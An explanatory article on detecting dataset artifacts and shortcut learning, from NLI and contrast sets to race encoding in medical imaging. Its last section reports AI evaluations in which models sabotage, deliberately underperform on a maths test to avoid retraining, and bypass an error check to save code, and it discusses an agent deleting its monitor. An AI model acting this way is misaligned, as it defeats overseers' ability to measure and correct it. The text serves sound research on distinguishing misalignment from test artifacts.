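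*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that have no effect on the label from those that affect it but can't settle it alone. A model should ignore the first kind. Negation in SNLI is the second kind, and a model can't ignore it because removing a "not" may change the right answer. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too much balancing to remove such correlations throws away meaningful signal.

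Gardner and colleagues' stricter rule makes sense for testing whether a model can handle negation and sarcasm, but Eisenstein's position is more practical for most other purposes. For example, offensive words should help to identify hate speech. In the dataset of tweets, though, Zhang and colleagues found that a list of offensive words carried 0.563 of the 0.649 bits of usable information. The full tweets carried 0.086 bits more than the list, which is enough to pass a test with a threshold of 0.01 bits but not 0.1. The investigator has to decide how much of the task such a list should be able to solve.

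### What a finding licenses

A positive finding shows that, in data collected this way, a certain feature or part of the input predicts the label to a certain degree. That is enough reason to stop treating a high score as proof of the intended skill, and to report the partial-input score beside it. It doesn't show how a full-input model gets its answers. To learn that, researchers have to test whether the model uses the cue, for example by changing the cue and seeing whether the model's answers change. Román Jaimes, whose hypothesis-only model reached 61.6% on SNLI, therefore goes too far in arguing that any performance between 33.3% and 61.6% likely relies on spurious correlations.

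A negative finding shows only that a particular method, with a particular amount of data, didn't find the kind of pattern it looks for. With the correction for 28,000 words, the $z$-test would miss a word that appears in 100 items about nine times out of ten, even if the word's true share of contradictions were 50% rather than the expected third. An average over a whole dataset can also hide a pattern in parts of it. Zhang and colleagues found that the rarity of the words in a response carried only 0.006 bits of information about Reddit users' preferences overall, which is below their threshold, but it passed the threshold on some specialist forums, including the one for science questions.

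## Does the model actually use the artifact?

Researchers can test whether a model uses an artifact by editing the model's inputs and seeing whether its answers change, or by editing the training data and comparing the models that result. Editing inputs takes less compute and shows whether the model reacts to the feature, but training a second model can also show whether the reaction came from the suspect data.

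### Editing the input

The most direct edit changes the suspect feature but not the correct answer. If a model seems to judge film reviews by the ratings in their text, a researcher can delete "8/10" from a favourable review and see whether the model still calls it positive. The flip rate is the share of the model's answers that change.

The flip rate can miss a real effect, because a cue may shift a model's confidence without changing its answer. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work out how large the shift should be for a model that has learned its training distribution exactly. They assume that the cue and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known. If $p_0$ is the probability of a positive label given the rest of the text, and $p$ is the model's probability when it also sees the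 cue $s$, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{positive})}{P(s \mid \text{negative})}.$$

Suppose 80% of the positive training reviews and 20% of the negative ones contain a rating. A rating then adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds of a positive label, and a missing rating subtracts the same amount. If the rest of a review makes a positive label 95% likely, the model's probability is 98.7% with the rating and 82.6% without it. The model predicts "positive" both times, so the flip rate is zero, even though the model relies on the rating as much as its training data warrant. Researchers should also compare the probabilities when they have access to them.

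In the reverse approach, researchers make a small edit that changes the correct answer but leaves the artifact in place, then count how often the model wrongly keeps its original answer. Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises in this way to test RoBERTa. A simple classifier based on words and short phrases got only 16% of their rewritten SNLI items right, so RoBERTa's much better results probably didn't come from obvious word cues in the new premises.

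Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that dataset makers write such edits for their own test items. They call the edited versions of an item its contrast set, and they wrote contrast sets for ten datasets. In DROP, a reading comprehension test, they changed words such as "shortest" to "longest" or swapped the dates of two events. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes. The writers worked without seeing a model's answers, which might have led them to tailor the edits to that model's weaknesses.

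A leading model for DROP scored 79.9 out of 100 on the original test and 54.2 on the edited items. On film reviews, where each edit reversed the sentiment, the language model BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. It classified both versions correctly for 77.8% of the reviews, so about 22% of the pairs had at least one error. Its error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, also add up to about 22%, so it must rarely have got both versions wrong. This means it gave the same answer to both versions in roughly a fifth of the pairs, even though their sentiments were opposite.

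The edits might have made the items harder, so Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves, each answering items that someone else had edited. On the film reviews, they scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell what pronouns and names refer to, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4 while the model's fell from 70.5 to 55.4, so added difficulty may account for nearly half of the model's drop.

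A model's score on a contrast set doesn't prove that it has the skill or that it relies on an artifact. It may do well because the edits cover only some of the possible changes, or badly because it overlooked the edit. It helps to test the same model with both edits that should change its answer and edits that shouldn't. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven AI judges that had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Human annotators determined which edits should change the verdict. The verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. A judge that always returned the same verdict would get 100% and 0%. If a model's answers rarely change when a suspect feature is edited, that is therefore weak evidence that it ignores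 the feature, unless the same model does respond to changes in meaning.

### What else an edit changes

It is hard to change one feature of a sentence and nothing else. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased one sentence of each question. Treating the two rates as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −2.4 to +4.0 percentage points. Gender may still have an effect of its own, but most of the 14.9% is probably due to general sensitivity to wording.

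The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit. In another test by Yang and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed 6% of its answers to one medical question when paraphrases altered 5% of the text, and 14% when they altered 60%. They then reanalysed an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical cases, using paraphrases of matched length. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect, all for the smaller model and an edit that added colourful language.

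Such a strict baseline could hide real effects, so they checked it on an edit that ought to matter. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", and the flip rate was 84 points above the baseline. The direction of a change can also reveal an effect that barely raises the flip rate. When they changed the gender in short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse, a larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 points above the baseline. But changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit on average, which paraphrasing would not be expected to do.

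Researchers often use language models to make these edits, but the models tend to make other improvements to the text too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *RATE*, a study of reward models, which score other models' responses during training. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The first letter doesn't seem to affect the reward model's scores, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

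They correct for this by having the model rewrite the review a second time. GPT-4o changed the first rewrite so that it began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. This method works if the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions and if the effect of those changes doesn't depend on the feature under study.

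Those conditions can fail. Matton and colleagues point out that one version of a feature may need only a small, natural substitution while another needs a longer, clumsier rewrite. A model might then react to the clumsiness. Their theory also requires that every edited text could have occurred in the training data. Jia and Wu trained models with "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option, then tested them on inputs unlike the training data, with the tag beside every option. The Qwen and Llama models still answered 80% and 74% of the questions correctly, but Gemma answered only 37% correctly. Because every option had the tag, Gemma can't have been following it to a particular wrong answer, and the unfamiliar input may have confused it. Researchers who edit whole scenarios to test AI agents face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

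### Training a matched control

A model's reaction to an edit that changes only the artifact may come from a tendency it had before it saw the suspect data. To check whether that data caused the reaction, researchers train two copies of the same model, one on the original data and one on a version without the artifact, and test both on the same edited examples. The two datasets must be equally difficult and the same size, so deleting the suspect examples and retraining isn't always a good comparison.

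Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, applied this method to GooseReason-0.7M, a set of over 700,000 multiple-choice items for reinforcement learning. To make each item, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (*Golden Goose*, 2026) gave GPT-5 a text with worked reasoning, such as a solution to a maths problem, and had it remove some important steps and write plausible but wrong replacements. The model in training has to pick the steps that belong in the gap, and a program checks its choice. Because the correct option comes from the source text and GPT-5 wrote all the wrong ones, a model could learn to spot GPT-5's writing instead of following the reasoning.

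Xin first tested whether a classifier could detect the difference without understanding the text, using five surface features: the share of rare words, the variation in word length and in sentence length, the unpredictability of the characters, and the mix of parts of speech. Its AUROC was 0.562 overall, 0.584 for maths, 0.583 for science and 0.416 for code. If the scores of right and wrong options follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.562 means picking the highest-scoring of four options would be right about 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

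To explain the result for code, Xin looked at ten code items by hand. In all ten, the wrong options differed from the right one by a single token, such as "<" in place of ">". This suggests that right and wrong code options usually look almost the same, though with only ten items the true share could be as low as about 70%. According to Lu and colleagues, the code items came from solutions that another model had written, so the correct options were machine-written too.

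With more than 100,000 code options, an AUROC of 0.416 is too far below 0.5 to be chance. Near-identical options don't explain it either, because they would give an AUROC of 0.5. The low score may come from how the data were split. If options from the same question ended up in both the training and the test part, a correct option in the test part would have near-copies in the training part that were all labelled "wrong", and the classifier would learn to give it a low score. The classifier may instead have learned a pattern from prose that is reversed in code. Reversing its scores would then give 0.584, so the artifact in code would be as strong as in maths.

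For the main experiment, Xin made a control dataset by having a small language model paraphrase every option, right and wrong, so that they would all share one style. Paraphrasing might have fixed the errors in the code options, so the model changed only their variable names, formatting and comments. Xin then trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 1,000 items per subject, one with the original options and the other with the paraphrased ones.

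Both copies took a test of 900 new items with four options each, in three versions. The original version was unchanged. In the neutralised version, every option was a paraphrase. The adversarial version was the same except that one wrong option had its original wording. Xin reasoned that this option would attract a model that had learned to prefer authentic-looking text, and defined

$$\text{exploitation gap} = \text{accuracy on neutralised items} - \text{accuracy on adversarial items}.$$

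| Test version | Trained on original data | Trained on paraphrased data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| Neutralised | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Adversarial | 19.1% | 20.7% |
| Exploitation gap | 0.021 | 0.027 |

If a model had learned the shortcut from the original data, the gap should be larger for the model trained on that data. It was slightly smaller, so Xin concludes that the model did not exploit the artifact under this training budget.

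### How much the null result rules out

The difference between the two gaps is 0.021 − 0.027 = −0.006. A rough standard error follows from the four accuracies behind it, if one treats them as independent:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.212 \times 0.788 + 0.191 \times 0.809 + 0.233 \times 0.767 + 0.207 \times 0.793}{900}} \approx 0.027.$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.053, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.9 to +4.7 percentage points. The upper end would mean a substantial shortcut, because the original data would have lowered the model's score on the adversarial items by an extra 4.7 points, more than a fifth of the questions it got right in the neutralised version.

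The true interval may be narrower, because the same items appear in both versions. If a model's results on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 3.8 points. The published averages don't show the actual correlation.

However, the calculation covers only the choice of test items, and each model was trained only once, so another seed could have given a different result. In *Phantom Gains*, a 2026 audit of self-improving models, resampling the test problems gave an interval from 0.46 to 0.79 for one measure, while three training seeds ranged from 0.55 to 1.53. Resampling therefore understated the uncertainty by a factor of about three. If the same factor applied here, the interval would widen to about −17 to +15 points, but nobody knows whether it does.

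Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating in advance the smallest effect a study would probably detect. For an 80% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 7.6 points in Xin's test. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a 2026 study of biases that language models don't mention, calculates this minimum for its own tests. The biases it found averaged 3.4 points, and Xin's test would usually miss an effect of that size. Detecting a 2-point difference would take several seeds and about 13,000 test items, or half as many items if the correlation is 0.5. GooseReason has enough items.

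How low a detection limit needs to be depends on how large the effect could be. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents in markets, tested whether a change in the agents' prompts made their prices more accurate. In one setting, the smallest detectable improvement was 0.38 but the total error was only 0.28, so even eliminating the error would probably have gone undetected. In a harder setting, the figures were 0.36 and 0.69, so finding no effect was informative. In Xin's test, the largest possible gap for the model trained on original data is 21.2 points, its entire accuracy on the neutralised items, so the test could detect near-total reliance on the cue but not moderate reliance.

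Another problem is that both models did only slightly better than guessing on the original items. Guessing would give 25%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The model trained on the original data did significantly worse than guessing on the neutralised items, and got only 10.3% of the neutralised maths items right. Some of its answers may not have been valid letters, or the prompt length limit may have cut off some options. Either would leave fewer usable answers in which to detect a shortcut.

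Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy by 7.1 points in one model and 6.6 in the other, about three times the exploitation gap. Both models may already have been relying on the original wording, or the small paraphraser may have damaged the questions. Xin didn't report the classifier's AUROC on the paraphrased options, which would have helped to show whether paraphrasing had removed the artifact.

A larger test would still not have settled the question, because the adversarial items don't contain the suspected cue. The option restored to its original wording is a wrong answer, which GPT-5 wrote. A learned preference for source text would not lead a model to choose it, and a learned tendency to avoid GPT-5's style would make the model less likely to choose it, which would reduce the gap. A weak version of the shortcut could therefore produce the slightly smaller gap, but a difference of 0.6 points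 is not evidence that it did. A better test would use wrong options taken from real sources, such as a step from elsewhere in the same solution.

### A cue that models did use

Jia and Wu's experiment with reward tags gave a much clearer result. After training on 8,000 tagged commonsense questions, their models followed a misplaced tag almost every time. Qwen did so on 97% of 300 test questions, compared with 16.4% after training without tags, and the sampling error on that difference is about 4 points either way.

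The tag's meaning hardly mattered during training. Models trained with the nonsense tag "(Florp: 5)" followed it on 99–100% of the questions. An instruction to ignore the tag had almost no effect on the two models Jia and Wu tried it with. When Jia and Wu put the tag on a random option, right or wrong, the models still chose that option at least 99% of the time.

Some runs used a closer control than training without tags. The tag appeared on every training question but marked the correct option only half the time, so the inputs looked the same and only the tag's reliability differed. On a set of science questions, Qwen models trained this way followed a misleading tag an average of 5.3% of the time over three seeds (standard deviation 0.4 points), compared with 94.6% (standard deviation 3.6 points) for models trained with a perfectly reliable tag. On maths questions, the rate of following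 the tag rose sharply when the tag was right roughly 86–94% of the time in training.

Reliability is probably the main reason the two experiments came out so differently. A tag that was right half the time had little influence, even though it was a better guide than GooseReason's surface features, which would pick the right option in about 31% of four-option questions. The comparison isn't exact, because Qwen could answer 91% of the science questions without the tag, so the tag could help it only a little. Xin's model could hardly do its task, so a weak cue might have helped it more.

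The form of the cue seems to matter less. The surface features in GooseReason are spread across a whole passage, while a reward tag is short and always looks the same. But when Jia and Wu replaced the tag with a short descriptive elaboration of the correct option and later moved it to a wrong option, Qwen followed it 99.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the control. A model can evidently learn a cue in ordinary prose if the cue is reliable enough.

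The amount of training differed too. Jia and Wu's models went through their 8,000 questions three times, and each time the training data supplied the correct letter. Xin's models trained for 60 steps with a batch size of 8, so they saw at most 480 questions and made only two attempts at each. The method learns by comparing attempts, so a question is useful only if one attempt succeeds and the other fails. At an accuracy of about 28%, that happens for at most 40% of the questions, which leaves fewer than 200. But a small number of examples can be enough when the cue is reliable and the training data include the answers. In one of Jia and Wu's runs, only about 61 of 6,000 training questions had tags. After this training, Gemma's accuracy was 47.8% when the tag was on a wrong option, compared with 81.5% for a model trained without tags.

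An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a perfectly reliable cue to the GooseReason items and training the same small model for the same 60 steps. If the model didn't learn even that cue, we could infer little about the dataset from its failure to use a much weaker one. If it did, the weakness of the original artifact would be the more likely explanation.

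## How are suspected causes ruled out one at a time?

Training a matched control, as Xin did, requires a specific suspected cause. Researchers often start with an unexplained result and a long list of possible causes. The best-documented case comes from medical imaging. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task most radiologists believe to be almost impossible. On chest X-rays, the networks identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.94–0.99, and still reached 0.96–0.98 on data from other hospitals.

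Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social and legal category, so there was no obvious reason for an X-ray to reveal it. The practical worry was that a network trained to diagnose disease could use race as a shortcut.

### The list of suspects

The researchers tested some suspected causes by checking how well each one predicted race without the image. They tested others by removing them from the images, or by comparing only patients who were alike in that respect, and then checking whether the network could still predict race.

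| Suspect | Test | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index (BMI) | Predict race from BMI alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| BMI | Test the network within groups of similar BMI | 0.92–0.99 |
| Disease frequency | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Disease frequency | Test the network on patients with no findings | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest pixels, where bone shows up | 0.94–0.96 |
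| Brightness | Predict race from average pixel values | 0.50 |
| Image resolution | Use images of 160 × 160 pixels or more | above 0.95 |
| Image quality | Add noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Image quality | Blur the image | 0.64–0.72 |
| Image regions | Cover the areas that seemed most important to the network | 0.67 or more |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Predict race from all of them, without the image | 0.64–0.65 |

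BMI can't be the main explanation for how the network predicts race from X-rays, because BMI predicts race hardly better than guessing and the network did as well among patients of similar BMI as it did overall. The researchers also tested image regions by dividing each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases the network did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. Networks could also still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

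The researchers ruled out disease frequency less thoroughly than BMI. When they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUROC was only 0.75, a result the article lists in a table but doesn't discuss in the main text. The drop doesn't prove that disease frequency matters, because equalising the diseases may have left much less training data.

In the paper's summary, the researchers state that the networks' ability is "not due to proxies" for race. They are more careful in the discussion, where they grant that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible, and say only that they couldn't identify any that explained the result.

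### What elimination can miss

The more careful wording is right, because many weak causes can produce a strong effect together. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve of the same width in two groups, with the averages $d$ standard deviations apart. Its AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $k$ such features are independent and equally informative, the best combination of them separates the groups by $\sqrt{k}\,d$. So if each has an AUROC of $A$ by itself, together they have

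$$\text{AUROC}_k = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\right).$$

If each feature alone has an AUROC of $A = 0.60$, five features together give 0.71, ten give 0.79 and 42 give 0.95. Removing one of the 42 would lower the AUROC only from 0.950 to 0.948. An investigator who tested the features by removing one at a time would rule out each of them, even though together they explained the whole result.

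The groups in these datasets differ in several ways at once. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, a 2023 study by Glocker and colleagues, used the same samples as Gichoya and colleagues. In one dataset, Black patients were on average 5–8 years younger than the White and Asian patients. In another, 60% of the Black patients were women, compared with 43% of the White patients. The combined test in the last row of the table considers such differences together, and its result of 0.65 shows that the recorded ones aren't enough to explain the model's behaviour. But the test covers only what the hospitals recorded. For example, a BMI value gives little information about where a patient carries fat, which a network may be able to detect.

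Redundant causes are another difficulty, because if two features are each enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one changes nothing. In the grid experiment, one square usually contained enough information, so covering another square couldn't show whether the network had been using it.

A few recorded differences between patients may explain how a network predicts race from ultrasound videos of the heart. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained a network that distinguished White patients from others with an AUROC of only 0.59. A simple model given the patients' other illnesses but no video reached 0.62. They then built training sets in which race increasingly coincided with sex, or with being over 65. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, and the highest values approached the network's AUROC for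 age or sex itself. A single confounder can therefore contribute a lot, although the overlap in the hospital's own data was far smaller, with men making up 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients.

### Suspects that came later

Elimination can also fail because researchers left the true cause off their list, or listed it in the wrong form. Gichoya and colleagues had considered how hospitals take the images. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital still recognised race, and the researchers noted that everyone in two of their datasets was imaged in the same locations and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

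The same X-ray machine can take different views. In a frontal chest X-ray, the beam can pass through the body from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, which is common when the patient is too ill to stand. If one racial group gets the front-to-back view more often, a model can use the view as a clue to race. In 2024, Lotter reported in *Nature Communications* that such acquisition settings influence race recognition. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cite his work in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* as evidence that technical settings such as the view are major contributors.

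The view can also affect diagnosis. A diagnostic model gives each image a score and reports disease when the score exceeds a threshold. If scores are lower for one view, a single threshold misses more disease in those images, and patients who usually get that view are underdiagnosed. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) report in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that Lotter reduced the difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups by choosing a separate threshold for each view. Some of the difference therefore depended on the view, and he could reduce it without changing the information about race in the model.

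Lotfinia and colleagues' results suggest that the X-ray view doesn't fully explain differences in false alarm rates between racial groups. They tested 117 chest X-ray models and found a statistically significant difference within hospitals in 114. The difference remained significant in 102 models when they also held the view fixed, and in 88 when they held both view and age fixed. Some of that decline may come from the smaller groups, in which a real difference is harder to detect.

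Splitting the data into smaller groups can also make a suspected cause look more important than it is. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had significantly different AUROCs for different racial groups, but none did within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. This doesn't establish that the hospital was the cause, because in one of them the median difference was 0.060, almost the same as the 0.059 in the pooled data. The difference expected by chance had risen from 0.035 to 0.046, so a gap of the same size no longer counted as significant.

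Brightness also became a possible cause again. Average pixel values had given an AUROC of 0.50, but two images can have the same average and very different mixtures of light and dark. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted how many pixels had each shade of grey, and according to Sutariya and Petersen, those counts alone were enough to identify race.

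Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, used heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White people, matched for age and sex and all from one scanning centre. A network told the two groups apart with 95.9% accuracy. When the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, accuracy fell to 55.4%, close to guessing. It was still 91.3% when they blurred the heart and kept everything else. Testing both parts of the image gives much stronger evidence than only removing one of them. Together, the results show that most of the information lies outside the heart, probably in the fat under the skin and in distortions from the scanning process.

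Lee and colleagues also report that accuracy fell to 55.4% when they matched people for BMI as well as age. That would make body fat the main explanation, in contrast to the X-ray results. But they report the same figure for the cropped images, so it may be a mistake.

Researchers wanted to explain why programs for outlining the heart on a scan work better for some racial groups than others. Among Black participants, the strongest predictor of a good outline was the year of the scan, and by chance the White participants had been scanned earlier, so scan year was a plausible cause. When the researchers matched the groups by year and repeated the experiment, the bias didn't change, so they dismissed the correlation as spurious.

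Software can now suggest possible causes that nobody has thought of. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a tool that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. The tool associated images of White patients with details such as implanted ports and the position of breathing tubes, which depend more on hospital practice than on anatomy. These details are only candidate causes until someone tests them. None of these studies explains the full AUROC of 0.94–0.99 on chest X-rays, and Sutariya and Petersen still describe the racial signal as spread across the whole image.

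### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

For a diagnostic model, it may matter less how the network recognises race or age than whether this affects its diagnoses. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, devised a test for this. Their networks have an encoder, which turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, and an output layer, which turns those numbers into a diagnosis. The test works as follows:

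1. Train the network to diagnose a condition, and add a second output layer that predicts the patient's age.
2. Adjust how the second task affects the encoder. A positive setting makes the encoder represent age more strongly, and a negative one pushes age information out. With 25 settings and five seeds each, this gives 125 models.
3. Freeze each encoder and train a new output layer to predict age from it. The smaller its average error, the more strongly the encoder represents age.
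4. Measure how much each model's error rates change with the patient's age.
5. Check whether the models that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

For step 4, the researchers fit two logistic regressions of the model's decisions on age, one for patients who have the condition and one for patients who don't. The unfairness score $s$ is the average size of the two slopes. The odds of a positive diagnosis change by a factor of about $e^{10s}$ for every ten years of age, so a score of 0.01 means the odds change by about 10.5% per decade.

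The first condition was effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Age predictions from an ordinary diagnostic model's encoder were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age and 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age. Across the 125 models, the rank correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.22 (p = 0.016), so models that encoded less information about age were slightly fairer. To check the method, Brown and colleagues removed training examples until patients with effusion were 11.2 years older on average than those without, up from about three years. The correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation was 0.12 and not significant.

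Another experiment tested race as a possible shortcut in models that detect an enlarged heart. This one measured encoding by the AUROC for race, so a positive correlation indicates a shortcut. The correlation was 0.47. Some of the models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

The results for acne were different. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions, the models encoded age strongly, and they were much worse at recognising acne in older people. Yet unfairness didn't change significantly with how strongly the models encoded age (correlation −0.18, p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that the unfairness probably had another cause, such as acne looking different in older patients.

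That contrast is weaker than it seems. The p-values imply roughly a hundred models in each comparison, which gives each correlation a standard error of about 0.1, so the −0.18 for acne and the −0.22 for effusion are statistically indistinguishable, even though only one counts as a shortcut. The evidence from the deliberately skewed and balanced datasets is much more convincing.

Training an encoder to discard information about age may also damage other features, and a model that gets worse at diagnosis may look fairer only because its answers depend less on the image. Brown and colleagues excluded models with an AUROC below 0.8, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. They also point out that the test can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure the size of its effect.

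### Encoding without use

A network can encode an attribute that has no influence on its diagnoses. Features that describe the shape of a chest carry information about the patient's sex whether or not the output layer uses it. Sutariya and Petersen note that Glocker and colleagues found diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs, which can't have learned race as a shortcut to lung disease.

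Brown and colleagues compared effusion models that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5–9.5 years. Models trained on the balanced data had an average unfairness score of 0.0016, or about 1.6% per decade, compared with 0.0384, or about 47% per decade, for those trained on the skewed data.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how much diagnosis relied on a patient attribute by subtracting the part of each encoder's output that the attribute could predict, then training a new diagnostic layer on the remainder. They could read sex from the original output with an AUROC of 0.94, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by less than 0.001. For race, the figures were 0.83 and 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.77, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.018. The diagnostic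 layer seems to rely on attributes that correlate with the diagnosis in the data, even when other attributes are easier to read.

Removing race information from the encoder's outputs barely changed the gap in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. But the method removes only linear information, meaning what a weighted sum of those outputs can reveal. A small neural network could still recover race with an AUROC of 0.91, so a more flexible diagnostic model might still use it.

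By contrast, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports that erasing linear demographic information reduced age-related gaps in underdiagnosis. This is compatible with the earlier AUROC result because underdiagnosis depends on the threshold and AUROC doesn't. An intervention that shifts one group's scores can change how many of its patients fall below the threshold without changing how well the model ranks them.

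Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues found that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest fairness gaps, as MIT News (2024) reported. This comparison can't show that encoding demographics caused the gaps, since the models may differ in other ways. In Sutariya and Petersen's experiment, hiding everything outside the lungs lowered the AUROC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.566 on another hospital's data, but the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups hardly changed, going from 0.078 to 0.079.

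Even when erasing an attribute makes diagnosis worse, the model may not have been using it as a shortcut. Glaucoma and ageing both alter the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so erasing age may also erase signs of the disease. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) separates these explanations by pairing each patient with a healthy person of similar age. Age then no longer predicts the diagnosis, so a shortcut based on age becomes useless, while any real overlap should remain. In one set of eye photographs, erasing age and sex lowered AUROC by as much as 0.09 before matching but caused no detectable drop afterwards.

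In four other comparisons, a small effect remained after matching on age and looked like real biology. It disappeared when Sharma also matched the patients on sex. Anyone who checked only age would have mistaken a shortcut based on sex for a sign of disease.

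## Did the model misbehave, or did the test mislead it?

Researchers who want to know whether an AI agent would lie, cheat or resist its operators usually have to invent the situation, whereas chest X-rays come from real patients. They write the agent's instructions and the files and emails it will read, then count how often it misbehaves. A collection of these scenarios is a dataset, and it can have artifacts just as SNLI does.

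Some tests give instructions that a careful person could read in two ways, or two orders that the agent can't both follow, without saying which comes first. Many scenarios are implausible, such as an agent doing routine work that happens to open a memo about its own deletion. According to *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Gemini models can misbehave even when their reasoning describes the setting as contrived, and recognising this sometimes makes misbehaviour more likely. They tend to treat the scenario as a puzzle that calls for unconventional methods, or as a simulation in which nothing has consequences. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. They misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and many of those cases were due to "overeagerness", in which the models role-played too much or pursued the goal too hard.

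Here too, the right fix depends on the cause. Suppose a coding agent deletes the program that monitors it. If the agent was only trying to make the system faster, requiring a person to approve deletions may be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it would probably look for a way around that requirement.

### Reading the reasoning, then changing the scenario

Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) call this kind of inquiry model forensics. They first called it model incrimination, in a paper of the same name. They count a harmful act as misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's wishes, and as a mistake if it didn't.

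They first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and list the explanations it suggests. Then they change the prompt or the environment in a way that should affect the behaviour under one explanation but not another, run the model many more times, and compare how often the behaviour occurs. This change is a counterfactual edit applied to a whole scenario.

The researchers practised on six environments. One is a maths test adapted from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In an early version, the model finds a document saying that its developers won't deploy any model that scores above 50% on arithmetic, and will train the skill out of it. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. When the researchers attached the threat to low scores instead, R1 scored below 50% in only 5 of 432 runs, so it could do the arithmetic.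 The obvious explanation is that R1 was protecting itself.

R1's reasoning suggested an explanation other than self-protection. The model kept returning to what the user wanted, and sometimes concluded that the document was telling it to fail. The researchers therefore rewrote the scenario in two ways that left the threat in force but made clear that it wasn't an instruction. One version labelled the passage as a note for developers. The other moved it to a list of deleted text, which implied that the user hadn't meant the model to see it. A model protecting itself would have had the same reason to fail as before, but R1's rate fell to 4.2%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero.

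This is good evidence that R1 misread the document, though both edits may also have made the threat easier to overlook. The researchers are less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

In a contrasting case, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, had to add an automatic error check to a code library and then save its work. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model could either fix them all or go against the prompt by getting round the check. It got round the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

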